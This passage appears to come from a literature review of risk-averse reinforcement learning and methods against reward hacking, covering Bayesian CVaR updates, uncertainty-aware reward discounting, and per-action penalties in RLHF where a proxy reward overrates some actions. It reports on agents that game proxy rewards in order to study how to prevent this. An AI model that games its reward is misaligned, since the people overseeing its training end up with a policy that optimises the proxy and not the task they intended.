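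*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds CVaR into the Bellman update, with posteriors over both transition probabilities and rewards. This handles unknown dynamics, which BROIL's linear programme can't, but it also applies risk aversion at every step.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain rewards during training and reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in gridworlds. Interpreting this figure also requires knowing how well the agent performed the task, since an agent that never moved would cause few incidents too.

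Applying caution selectively across actions may lose less performance than applying it uniformly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a small test in which the proxy reward overrates some actions, and standard training converged on them. A single penalty on the whole policy helped somewhat but was too conservative, even at the best of 20 strengths. Weighting each action separately achieved the highest true reward. It reduced the influence of the overrated actions and left the policy freer to improve elsewhere.
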